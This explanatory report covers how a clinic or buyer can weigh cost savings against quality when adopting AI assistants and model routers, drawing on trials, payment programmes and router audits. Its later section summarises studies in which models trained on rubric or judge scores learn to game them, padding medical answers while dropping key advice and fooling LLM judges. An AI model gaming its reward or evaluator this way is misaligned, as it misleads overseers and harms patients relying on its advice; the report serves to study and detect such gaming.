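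The clinic can prevent this by keeping the baseline fixed. The second release has lost 3 points compared with the original assistant, so it has almost no chance of passing. The clinic can raise the baseline if quality improves, but should never lower it just because a slightly worse release has passed.

Keeping an old assistant available may be difficult, since vendors retire models. The clinic can instead save the original assistant's replies to a large set of messages and have each new release answer the same ones. Reviewers should judge the old and new replies together, because guidelines and reviewers' standards change, and they should not know which is which. The set also needs fresh messages from time to time, but the original assistant can't answer them if the vendor has withdrawn it.

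If no replies from the original remain, the clinic can still add up the losses measured at each release. This is less precise because the uncertainty accumulates too. With 5,000 separate messages per assistant in each of the five tests, the total would be a loss of 7.5 points, give or take almost 3, which is still enough to alert the clinic to a problem. None of these tests would detect a loss that begins between releases. Detecting one requires continuous monitoring.

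### The MASAI trial of breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden measured both savings and quality in a large randomized comparison, with a margin fixed in advance. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. The saving therefore came from a rule much like a router's, which uses fewer resources on cases predicted to be easy.

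*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women screened from 2021 to 2022. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarizes the workload and cancer detection figures below, which appeared earlier.

| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
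| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | Baseline |
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main quality measure was interval cancers, those that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. An increase in detection is harder to interpret, because some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. Sensitivity has the same weakness, since every additional cancer detected at screening raises it, whether or not finding the cancer helps the woman.

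The margin was 20%, so the trial had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of standard reading. An increase that large would have meant about one additional interval cancer for every 2,800 women, in return for roughly 2,500 fewer readings. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening passed.

The trial passed narrowly, even though the estimated rate of interval cancers was lower with AI than with standard reading. With the group sizes that The ASCO Post gives, the rates correspond to 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. By a rough calculation, two more in the AI group would have moved the upper limit of the confidence interval past 1.2, and the trial would have failed even though the AI group still had about 10% fewer interval cancers. These cancers are so rare that even 100,000 women gave barely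 enough data. The estimate and its confidence interval are therefore more informative than whether the trial passed.

The trial also did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes both a considerable reduction and a moderate increase. ICT&Health's headline, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, overstates the result. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers and the other group had 89, but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively, and a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

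*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the researchers checked safety before the final result by analyzing the first 80,033 women. They found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, and false positives were 1.5% in both groups. These results made a serious drop in detection very unlikely. The reduction in workload was public by 2023, but the interval cancer results did not appear until January 2026, so a screening program that adopted the system on the early results would have waited more than two years for the main evidence on quality.

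Gommers and colleagues also looked for losses within groups. The improvement in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. In extremely dense breasts, where cancers are harder to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Sensitivity did not improve similarly for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

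The result applies to a comparison with readings by two radiologists. Countries where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram have a different baseline and no second reading to eliminate, so a screening program there would need its own trial.

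## Weighing savings against quality: sums, floors and frontiers

A non-inferiority test can show that the clinic's new assistant loses less than 3 points of adherence, but not whether saving $10 a case is worth that loss or which of several passing assistants to buy. The clinic can decide with a weighted sum, which puts a price on lost quality and adds it to the cost. It can also set a quality floor, which is a minimum quality score, and buy the cheapest assistant that reaches it. A third method is to draw a Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no other option is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and choose from that set by judgment.

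These methods can give different answers even for a short list of options. Suppose the clinic can keep the old assistant, switch to the new one, buy a rival vendor's, or rely on the web page of standard advice, which costs almost nothing to run. A failure here means a departure from the guideline, and we assume for now that the percentages are exact.

| Option | Cost per case | Adherence | Total cost of 100 cases at $500 per failure | Total cost of 100 cases at $1,500 per failure |
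|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | $0 | 88% | $6,000 | $18,000 |
| New assistant | $30 | 90.5% | $7,750 | $17,250 |
| Rival assistant | $35 | 90% | $8,500 | $18,500 |
| Old assistant | $40 | 92% | $8,000 | $16,000 |

With a weighted sum, the clinic chooses the web page if each failure costs $500 and the old assistant if each failure costs $1,500. With a floor of 90%, the clinic chooses the new assistant. The frontier rules out only the rival, which costs more than the new assistant and follows the guideline less often.

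### Weighted sums

Health economists call one version of the weighted sum net monetary benefit:

net monetary benefit = value of one unit of quality × units of quality − cost

For every 100 cases, the new assistant saves $1,000 compared with the old one and adds 1.5 failures. The change in net benefit is $1,000 minus 1.5 times the cost of a failure, so switching pays only if a failure costs less than about $667. This threshold is equivalent to the earlier weight of 0.15 points of adherence per dollar.

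The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio gives the same figure without a price chosen in advance:

ratio = difference in cost ÷ difference in quality

The ratio here is −$1,000 ÷ −1.5, or about $667 saved per additional failure. It is easy to misread because it doesn't show the direction of the change. The ratio would be about −$667 both for an assistant that saved $1,000 and prevented 1.5 failures and for one that cost $1,000 more and added 1.5 failures.

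The ratio also becomes unstable when the difference in quality is close to zero. In the matched comparison of 2,000 messages, the loss was between 0.5 and 2.5 points, so the ratio is between $400 and $2,000 per failure. With only 500 separate messages per assistant, the interval for the loss includes zero, and the ratio has no meaningful range. Net benefit doesn't have this problem. At $500 per failure, it is $250 per 100 cases in the matched comparison, with an interval from −$250 to $750.

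A weighted sum assumes that every failure costs the same. Suppose a missed flu-shot reminder costs $20, and telling a patient with chest pain to wait costs $30,000 on average. If 1 in 100 of the additional failures is the dangerous kind, the average cost per failure is about $320, and the new assistant saves more than those failures cost. If it is 1 in 30, the average is about $1,020, and it doesn't. The clinic would need a separate price for each type of failure and a sample large enough to estimate how often the rare ones occur.

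The best argument for the sum is consistency. Every clinic with a budget trades quality for money somewhere. If it spends $2,000 to prevent a failure in one department but won't spend $200 to prevent a similar one in another, it could prevent more failures by moving the money. The argument is weaker when the savings leave the clinic, because the patients who get worse care then receive nothing in return. A large enough saving can also justify almost any loss of quality, so that at $500 per failure, the clinic should, by the sum, replace its assistant with the web page.

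Some published scores combine cost and quality in a way that makes it hard to see how much quality a given saving can offset. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranks model routers by a weighted harmonic mean of accuracy and a cost score, with cost given a tenth of the weight of accuracy. The cost score is logarithmic and runs from $0.0044 per thousand queries to $200, the cost of the most expensive model. For a router with 70% accuracy, cutting the cost from $1 to $0.50 offsets a loss of about 1.1 points of accuracy. If the scale ended at $20, the same saving would offset about 2.5 points. The ranking of two cheap routers can therefore depend on the price of a model that neither uses.

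### Quality floors

With a floor, the clinic solves a constrained problem:

minimize cost, subject to quality ≥ floor

The standard way to solve it is to turn the constraint into a penalty, which gives the Lagrangian:

cost + λ × (floor − quality)

Here λ is the price of quality at the floor, or how much the cost would fall if the clinic lowered the floor by one unit. Setting a floor therefore implies a price for quality without anyone having to state it.

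Suppose the clinic sends a random share of its messages to the old assistant and the rest to the web page. Every 100 messages sent to the old assistant cost $4,000 and prevent four failures, so λ is $1,000 per failure. To meet a floor of 90%, the clinic would send half its messages to the old assistant, at an average of $20 a case. To match the new assistant's 90.5%, it would send five-eighths of its messages to the old assistant, at an average of $25 a case, which is $5 less than the new assistant costs. This is why no price of failure makes the new assistant the best choice in a weighted sum, although it is on the frontier of the four options in the table.

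The main practical difference is that a weighted sum fixes the price of a failure and lets quality vary, while a floor fixes quality and lets the price vary. If the old assistant's cost doubled, a clinic that valued a failure at $1,500 would switch entirely to the web page. A clinic with a floor would keep using the assistant, and might not notice that it was now paying $2,000 per failure prevented unless someone calculated λ.

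Floors are most convincing when no saving would justify certain failures, or when a law or professional standard already sets a minimum. People may also find it easier to agree on a minimum than on a dollar value for a missed diagnosis. But the floor has to be a hard constraint, because a penalty for falling below it may be too small to enforce it. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* gives an example with a quality floor of 0.950. A cheap model costs $0.0006 per query with quality 0.949, and an expensive one costs $0.015 with quality 0.950. With a penalty of $2 per unit of missing quality, the cheap model still has a much lower total cost. The penalty would have to exceed $14.40 per unit for the expensive model to be chosen.

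A floor on average quality can hide a loss in one group of queries. A cheap model that is right 99% of the time passes a 99% floor even if it is always wrong about one kind of drug interaction. The same paper suggests a separate floor for each group of queries that matters, and warns against setting a floor as a percentage of another model's score. If the other model scores 99%, a floor at 95% of that score would allow accuracy to fall to 94.05%, with almost six times as many errors.

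Even a strictly enforced floor doesn't protect quality that nobody measures, because spending on it only adds to the cost. The cheapest assistant that meets the clinic's floor will not ask how patients are coping at home. A floor also doesn't reward measured quality above the minimum, so an assistant with 95% adherence has no advantage over one with 90%. A weighted sum does reward that extra quality, but it also ignores what nobody measures.

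A British program that pays family doctors for meeting quality indicators provides evidence about what happens to quality that isn't rewarded. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, a systematic review, includes 19 indicators that never earned a payment. After one year, performance on these was typically in line with earlier trends, but after three years the median was 1.9 points worse than those trends predicted. When the program stopped paying for 31 other indicators, the median fell 12.8 points below expectations within three years, though some doctors may have kept doing the work and only stopped recording it. The program rewards quality rather than savings, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects of rewarding cost cuts.

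### Pareto frontiers

A frontier doesn't require a price for failures or a minimum quality. Managers who disagree about the cost of a failure can still agree to drop the rival assistant. They can also see each measure separately, including those nobody knows how to price. Lu and colleagues similarly publish separate rankings of routers for robustness, speed and how often they find the cheapest model that answers correctly.

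The frontier becomes less useful as the number of measures grows, because fewer candidates are beaten on every measure. Suppose 20 candidates differ at random and the measures are unrelated. With cost and one quality measure, about 4 candidates will be on the frontier. With cost and four quality measures, about 14 will be, some only because they were lucky in the test.

Someone also has to choose a point on the frontier, and that choice implies a price for lost quality, just as a floor does. A sensible compromise is to set floors for dangerous failures, put a price on other losses of quality, and show managers the frontier so they can see what they are giving up.

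### The Alternative Quality Contract

In 2009 Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, a private health insurer, began to reward doctors for savings and quality together. Under its Alternative Quality Contract, each group of doctors had a budget for all its patients' care, adjusted for how ill they were. If the group spent less, it kept part of the savings, and if it spent more, it bore part of the excess. The insurer also scored each group on 64 quality measures, with outcomes counting three times as much as processes. In simplified form:

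payment = quality bonus + share of savings × savings

The quality score determined both the bonus and the share, so better quality was worth more to a group that saved more. (Medicare's WISeR program also adjusts its vendors' share of the savings for performance.)

*Health Care Spending, Utilization, and Quality 8 Years into Global Payment* (Song, 2019) used difference-in-differences to compare patients of the seven groups that joined in 2009 with privately insured people in eight other northeastern states. Over eight years, average annual spending on medical claims rose by $461 less per person under the contract, a saving of 11.7%. At first the savings came mostly from referring patients to cheaper providers, and later from providing fewer services. Relative to the comparison group, laboratory tests fell by 17%, CT scans by 14% and emergency department visits by 13%. Hospital admissions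 did not clearly change, which is some reassurance that doctors were not withholding urgently needed care.

Most quality measures improved more than the regional and national averages did. The first three rows of the table compare the averages before and after the contract began, and the last row compares 2009 with 2016.

| Patients who met the standard | Contract groups | New England | United States |
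|---|---|---|---|
| Care for chronic diseases such as diabetes | 81% → 88% | 85% → 85% | 79% → 79% |
| Preventive care for adults | 62% → 74% | 60% → 63% | 55% → 57% |
| Care for children | 83% → 90% | 75% → 79% | 64% → 68% |
| Control of blood pressure and blood sugar | 75% → 85% | Slight decline | Slight decline |

The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on spending. Song had no individual quality data for the comparison populations, so these figures are not adjusted for differences between patients. The outcome measures have no data from before the contract. Massachusetts was also changing its health care in other ways at the time. One of the study's four authors worked for the insurer during the period studied, according to Harvard Medical School's *Sustainable Savings*.

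The insurer also had to pay for the improvement. For the groups that joined in 2009 and 2010, adjusted savings in the first years were 9% of spending on claims, but bonuses and other payments to doctors came to 16–17%. From 2013 to 2016, savings were about 14% and payments 13–14%, so the insurer roughly broke even. The contract is good evidence that doctors can cut spending while measured quality rises, at least when there is waste to remove and the insurer pays generously for quality. It provides little evidence about contracts that reward savings alone.

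Most of the 64 measures in the quality score had nothing to do with mental health care, so that care offers a partial check on what the score left out. *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health*, a systematic review, covers the first three years. Patients used slightly less mental health care only if their doctors' group was financially responsible for its cost. The reduction could reflect neglect or less unnecessary care. Measures of the quality of addiction treatment did not change in those groups.

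The insurer later combined a sum with a floor. Rodriguez, Epstein and colleagues (2024), in *Launching Financial Incentives for Physician Groups to Improve Equity of Care*, describe contracts that base 20% of financial rewards on narrowing racial gaps in care. A group could narrow a gap by giving worse care to patients who had been doing better, so the insurer withholds the reward if a group improves equity at the expense of overall quality.

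### Model routing

Developers of routers usually work with a floor, because they want the lowest average cost at which quality stays acceptable. For a choice between two models, *Smart Model Routing* gives a formula for how many times cheaper this is than always using the more expensive one:

cost reduction = r ÷ (s × r + 1 − s)

Here r is the ratio of the two models' prices and s is the share of queries sent to the expensive one. If the expensive model costs 25 times as much and gets 5% of the queries, the total cost falls by a factor of 11.4. But the formula assumes queries are equally long. If the expensive model gets 2% of the queries and each of those uses 100 times as many tokens as each of the others, the total cost falls by a factor of only 1.46, compared with 16.9 if all were the same length.

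The savings also depend on whether the router can tell hard queries from easy ones. Suppose the cheap model is right 90% of the time and the expensive one 99%, but nothing in the queries indicates which ones the cheap model will get wrong. Even if the router predicts the cheap model's average success rate perfectly, it has to send about 89% of queries to the expensive model to reach 98% accuracy, which cuts the cost by only about 11%.

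*RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested a router that sets a quality threshold for each type of task. The router chooses among four models, picking the cheapest one it expects to meet the threshold. If that model's confidence in its answer seems low, the router sends the query to the next more expensive model, and the operator pays for both. Training replaces the strict constraint with a weighted sum that penalizes quality below the threshold.

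In an eight-week pilot at a company's customer service division, which handled about 5,000 queries a day, the router cut costs by 58% compared with always using the most expensive model. Two senior agents reviewed 500 of its responses and found 2.6% unacceptable, compared with 1.8% at baseline. The company accepted the increase, which would mean about 40 more unacceptable responses a day at full volume. The size of the increase is uncertain, because the reviewers found only 13 unacceptable responses and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 4.4%. Complaints did not change significantly, but the pilot was not a randomized comparison.

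### Picking the cheapest candidate that passes

Real quality scores are estimates, which causes a particular problem for buyers who use a floor. Suppose the clinic sets a floor of 90% and tests 20 assistants, each with a true adherence one standard error below the floor. The standard error is the typical size of a chance error in the score. With 2,000 messages per assistant, it is about 0.7 points, so each assistant truly follows the guideline about 89.3% of the time.

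Each assistant has about a 16% chance of scoring above the floor by luck. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 97%

The clinic will almost certainly find an assistant that seems acceptable, although none is. Testing them all on the same messages reduces this risk a little, because their scores then tend to be too high or too low together. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one seems acceptable is still about 65%.

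Choosing by cost makes the problem worse when better quality costs more. The cheapest candidates tend to be close to the floor or below it, where passing depends on luck. A candidate well above the floor would pass reliably, but the clinic rejects it if any cheaper one passes.

### An audit of router selection

Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, measured how often this happens with routers. They used RouterBench, a collection of language models' stored answers and costs on standard tests, divided into 19 types of task. They randomly split the data for each type 20 times, each time using 20% to build a set of candidate routers, 20% to audit them, and 60% to test the chosen router on new queries.

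The routers could decline to answer, so each had to meet a contract that set a minimum share of queries to answer (40% or 60%) and a maximum average error on those it answered (30%, 50% or 70%). The researchers chose the cheapest router that met both conditions in the audit. They found one in 91.8% of cases, but 32.2% of those routers broke the contract on the new queries. The average violation was 3.15 percentage points.

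More than half of the violations involved only the second condition, answering enough queries. A router can lower its error rate by declining hard queries, so a limit on errors needs to be paired with a minimum share of queries answered.

The 32.2% failure rate somewhat overstates the problem, because the final test is also a sample. A router that exactly met the contract would fail that test about half the time by chance. Still, half of the violations were larger than 1.94 points. Hu and colleagues found a similar failure rate, 334 out of 983 (34%), with routers that had learned to choose a model from the text of the query.

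The table compares other ways of choosing a router. With a margin, a router had to exceed the contract's requirement by that many points to qualify. The researchers then chose the safest qualifying router that cost at most 25% more than the cheapest one. The last row adds a confidence bound, so routers with less certain scores had to score higher to qualify.

| Rule | Found a router to use | Chosen routers that broke the contract | Average cost per query, relative to the first rule |
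|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that passes | 91.8% | 32.2% | 1.0 |
| Cheapest on one sample, then checked on another | 63.0% | 21.1% | 0.7 |
| 5-point margin | 87.7% | 7.3% | 1.4 |
| 10-point margin | 86.3% | 1.8% | 2.3 |
| Confidence bound plus 5-point margin | 85.8% | 0.7% | 2.4 |

The costs are only a rough guide, because they come from the decisions that minimized average cost and because each rule's average covers only the cases where it found a router. A plain 10-point margin did almost as well as the more complicated method, at a similar cost.

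Whether the safer rules are worth the money depends on how much a failure costs, so choosing a rule again requires a weighted sum. Hu and colleagues tried several hypothetical penalties. When a broken contract cost little more than twice as much as serving an average query, and using no router cost very little, the cheapest passing router was still the better choice despite its failures. When a broken contract cost 100 times as much, the confidence bound reduced the total cost by about 94%.

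Adding candidates can also reduce errors. In a separate test with a different contract, the share of chosen routers that failed fell from 9.6% with 7 candidates to zero with 35, probably because some of the new candidates were both cheap and well within the contract. The error rate depends more on how many cheap candidates are close to the limit than on the total number of candidates.

### A fresh test for the chosen system

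The usual remedy is to test the chosen system on data that played no part in choosing it. The clinic would set aside some messages before it compares the assistants, choose one using the rest, and test only that one on the messages it set aside. The new score is a fair estimate because the clinic didn't pick the assistant for doing well on those messages. The clinic needs a fresh estimate of the assistant's cost too, since it picked the assistant for looking cheap.

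The risk of passing a bad assistant also depends on the pass mark for the second test. If the assistant only has to score above the floor, one whose true quality is a standard error below it has a 16% chance of passing. This helps to explain why a fifth of the routers that passed a separate check in Hu and colleagues' audit still broke the contract. If the clinic requires the whole 95% confidence interval to be above the floor, the chance falls to about 0.15%.

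An assistant's true adherence must be somewhat above the floor for it to be likely to pass. With a floor of 90% and 2,000 fresh messages, true adherence must be about 92% for an 80% chance of passing. With 5,000 messages, about 91.2% is enough.

If the chosen assistant fails and the clinic tests the next cheapest on the same fresh messages, and then the next, it again risks choosing one that passes by luck. To avoid this, the clinic can collect new messages for each attempt, or decide in advance how many assistants it may try and make each test stricter the more it allows.

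## How quality measures are gamed and what held-out measures reveal

Quality can be weighed against savings only if a quality measure is part of the reward, the selection rule or the contract. Once it is, the system or its vendor benefits from a higher score whether or not patients get better care. Either can raise the score by tailoring output to the scorer, changing which cases count, recording cases differently, or meeting a threshold without improving the service.

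### Performing for the scorer

A program can't check medical advice the way it checks arithmetic, so developers often train language models on rubric scores instead. Another model, the judge, decides which of the rubric's criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested what this does to medical answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical rubrics and then scored it on HealthBench with two sets of criteria. The first set was the detailed, case-by-case kind that the training rewarded. The second set, which was kept out of the training, contained criteria that physicians had agreed on and measured whether an answer got the important decision right for the person.

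The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the first set but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the held-out set. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in text.

The weighted sum encourages this because points for easy items make up for missing the important one. The researchers showed this before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording an answer could change it. When they kept the same criteria but gave credit for a group only if an answer met every criterion in it, the trained model's held-out score was 34.9 instead of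 26.0. Their full method, which also rewrote the groups and added conditions that cancel the credit, scored 36.8, still far below the untrained model's score.

These experiments did not reward cutting costs, and the trained models wrote much longer answers. When the researchers halved the maximum length, answers became 42% shorter but the held-out score hardly changed, at 27.1. This suggests that a length penalty would not fix the problem, since a model under pressure to be brief can still keep the easy points and omit the hard decision.

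Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models checked the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit:

exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that all three reject ÷ newly credited criteria

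The rate rose from 39% to 65% during training, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger judge. The stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics, however. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, relevant and concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content.

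Language models judged the answers in both studies, so neither shows that clinicians would have preferred the untrained models. The results also varied by subject in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where two judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers but almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing.

Even that preference may not be reliable. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes small models that were trained on one model's scores and came near the top of a creative-writing benchmark scored by another. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, concludes that the small models' writing had fooled both the judge used in training and the one that scored the benchmark.

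*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the general pattern in 2022. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of people and trained proxy models to imitate it. They then optimized a language model against a proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell. One way to optimize is to generate many answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest, and for this method the curve is:

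gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the optimized behavior has moved from the original, calculated as the square root of the KL divergence. α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer needs a second measure to know when to stop optimizing.

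*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that other researchers found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. But training may have no useful early phase. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* retrained its models to follow the decline, the held-out score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

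### Changing which cases count

Companies that use customer service chatbots often track containment, the share of conversations the bot handles without passing them to a person. *Chatbot containment rate*, a definition from the chatbot vendor Decagon, counts a conversation as contained if the customer's problem is addressed, the customer seems satisfied, or the session "ends without a transfer request". The last condition includes people who gave up. Ada, another vendor, warns that customers often leave because the chatbot has failed them, which makes the measure misleading.

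Suppose 1,000 patients write to the clinic's assistant, and the clinic then makes the button for reaching a nurse harder to find:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant solves the problem | 600 | 600 |
| Patient gives up | 130 | 230 |
| Patient asks for a nurse | 270 | 170 |
| Containment | 73% | 83% |

Costs fall because nurses handle 100 fewer cases, and the official quality measure improves by 10 points. But the assistant solves no more problems than before, and 100 more patients leave without help.

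A stricter definition does not necessarily fix this. According to Microsoft's documentation, its chatbot software counts abandoned sessions separately, but it counts a session as resolved if the bot has reached its end-of-conversation step and the user doesn't respond. A designer could turn abandoned sessions into resolved ones by making the bot reach that step sooner. My AskAI's *What is Containment Rate?* claims that Zendesk counts a request as resolved if it stays closed for 72 hours, and that Gorgias does so when the customer doesn't reply. My AskAI competes with both, so buyers should check their own contracts.

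The clinic can find the missing failures by contacting a random sample of the patients who left without asking for a nurse. Suppose it phones 200 of them, 120 answer, and 24 say their problem was not solved. That is 20% of those who answered, but the true share among the 200 could be as low as 12% if all 80 who didn't answer got what they needed, or as high as 52% if none did. Calling back the people who didn't answer is the best way to narrow the range.

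Counting repeat messages is cheaper but misses people who don't come back. In a survey by Gartner (2026), only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. A patient who has given up on the assistant may phone the front desk, visit another clinic or do nothing, so the clinic would also have to check its other records.

### Recording cases differently

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover people who would otherwise be in traditional Medicare. The government pays insurers more for sicker members, based on a risk score calculated from the members' recorded diagnoses. Insurers therefore earn more by recording more diagnoses, a practice called coding intensity, even if their members are no sicker.

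*The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects that members' risk scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The government reduces all the scores by 5.9% to compensate. That leaves them about 4% too high, which MedPAC expects to cost $22 billion. The excess varied widely in 2024. Eight insurers had scores more than 20% above the traditional level, while 16% of members were in plans whose excess was smaller than the government's reduction.

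Insurers dispute the size of the problem. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for an industry group, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts coding intensity at only 1.5–2%.

Some additional coding is accurate. MedPAC lists fraud as one cause and more thorough records as another, since doctors in traditional Medicare may not report every diagnosis. It adds that the causes are often impossible to tell apart with the available data. The cause makes little difference to the payment system, because either way the scores are too high relative to the records used to set the price.

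The example concerns payment, but fuller coding also makes risk-adjusted death rates look better. A 10% rise in predicted deaths would lower the earlier hospital's adjusted rate from 12% to 10.9%. An AI system that writes clinical notes could have this effect by accident, by listing conditions that a busy doctor would have left out.

The clinic could check for this by having a nurse examine a random sample of patients and record their diagnoses without seeing the assistant's list. If patients seem to get sicker each year in the assistant's records but the nurse's findings stay the same, the records have changed more than the patients' health.

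### Meeting a threshold

In the early 2000s, English ambulance services had to reach 75% of potentially life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes. From 2002 the government included this target in annual star ratings, and the chief executives of services with no stars risked losing their jobs. In the year ending in March 2001, 3 of 32 services met the target. Four years later, 26 of 31 did.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that inspectors found staff had "corrected" response times to below 8 minutes in about a third of services. Response times normally form a fairly smooth curve, with fewer calls at each longer time, but some services' records had a spike at 8 minutes and suspiciously few calls just after it.

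Bevan and Hamblin (2009) explain the test in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*. The inspectors fitted a line to the number of calls at each response time between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. At most of the services they flagged, the actual number was outside the range that chance would explain. The shape of the whole curve also mattered. One service had spikes at every minute because its staff rounded many times to the nearest minute, which was poor record-keeping but not gaming.

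The target still seems to have improved the service. The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections added at most 6% to a service's performance, while performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. In Wales and Scotland, which had a similar target but no star ratings, ambulances reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time. A clinic that discovered some gaming might not be better off dropping the measure.

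Other ways of meeting the target leave no spike. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within 8 minutes. The recorded times would be accurate, but rural patients would wait longer. Services also decided for themselves which calls belonged in category A, and the share of calls they put there ranged from under 10% to over 50%. The threshold was somewhat arbitrary, because the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest keeps improving as response times fall below 8 minutes.

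Bevan and Hamblin mention a proposal to measure how often ambulance crews restart a patient's heart. If response times improved but this rate didn't, that would be a reason to ask how the times had improved. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that a later review changed the response-time limit to 7 minutes and the rules so that the clock stopped only when the right vehicle arrived. Under the earlier rules, a paramedic on a motorbike could stop it.

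The clinic can check whether its own scores bunch just above the bonus threshold. Suppose its vendor earns a bonus each month that adherence is at least 90%, based on 2,000 messages, and twelve monthly scores in a row are between 90.0% and 90.4%. If true adherence is 90.2%, chance alone should put more than a third of the months below 90%, and twelve passes in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. The vendor might be choosing which messages to submit, or rechecking only the failures until enough of them pass.

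Bunching can also come from real effort. Waiting times in English emergency departments clustered just below a four-hour limit, and staff could have caused that by hurrying to see patients who were close to the limit. Bunching is a good reason to inspect the records, but it doesn't prove that anyone falsified them.

### Designing a held-out measure

In the emergency departments, a held-out measure showed worse performance than the official figures. According to the official figures for 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital organizations saw 90% of patients in less than four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed by inspectors reported being seen that quickly. By 2004–05 the official figure had risen to 96% and the survey figure to 77%. Both sources suggest that waits became shorter, but the survey figure was about 20 points lower each time. Patients may misremember how long they waited, so the survey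 doesn't prove that the hospitals' records were wrong, but a gap that large needs explaining. Doctors reported that some hospitals had brought in extra staff and canceled operations while the government was measuring performance. Measuring at random, unannounced times would have made that harder.

A held-out measure is most useful when it has different weaknesses from the rewarded one. Patients' reports were a good check on hospital records because the hospitals didn't write them. One language model is a weaker check on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT model may overlook errors in another GPT model's writing because neither can recognize them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge also showed a decline in quality, but a smaller one.

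It is therefore worth paying experts to review at least a small sample. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists compared answers from several AI tools without knowing which tool had written them, and language models did the same task. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best, but not about the order of the others. The better-aligned judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, had average correlations of 0.47 and 0.27 with the specialists' ratings. Pooling several models' votes did not help, giving a correlation of −0.07.

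For the clinic, this means having doctors review a random sample of conversations each month. The clinic should draw the sample itself, because a vendor could leave out the bad ones. It should also mix in some of the old assistant's replies, unlabeled, to check whether the reviewers have become stricter or more lenient. Plotting the doctors' ratings next to the rewarded score would show any growing gap. The doctors can also help measure the exploitation rate by checking whether the new assistant deserved the credit it earned that the old one didn't.

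Developers have one more warning sign, which doesn't require an outside judge. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the model a rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. When the model was trained with the weak judge, this likelihood stopped rising at roughly the same point in training as the stronger judges' scores. Buyers usually can't use this method because it requires the model's internal probabilities.

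### When the held-out measure becomes a target

People may use any held-out measure to choose between systems, which makes it part of the selection rule. Promising never to train on it is therefore not enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the gold score could fall even when the researchers only picked the answers that a proxy reward model scored highest and left the model that wrote them unchanged.

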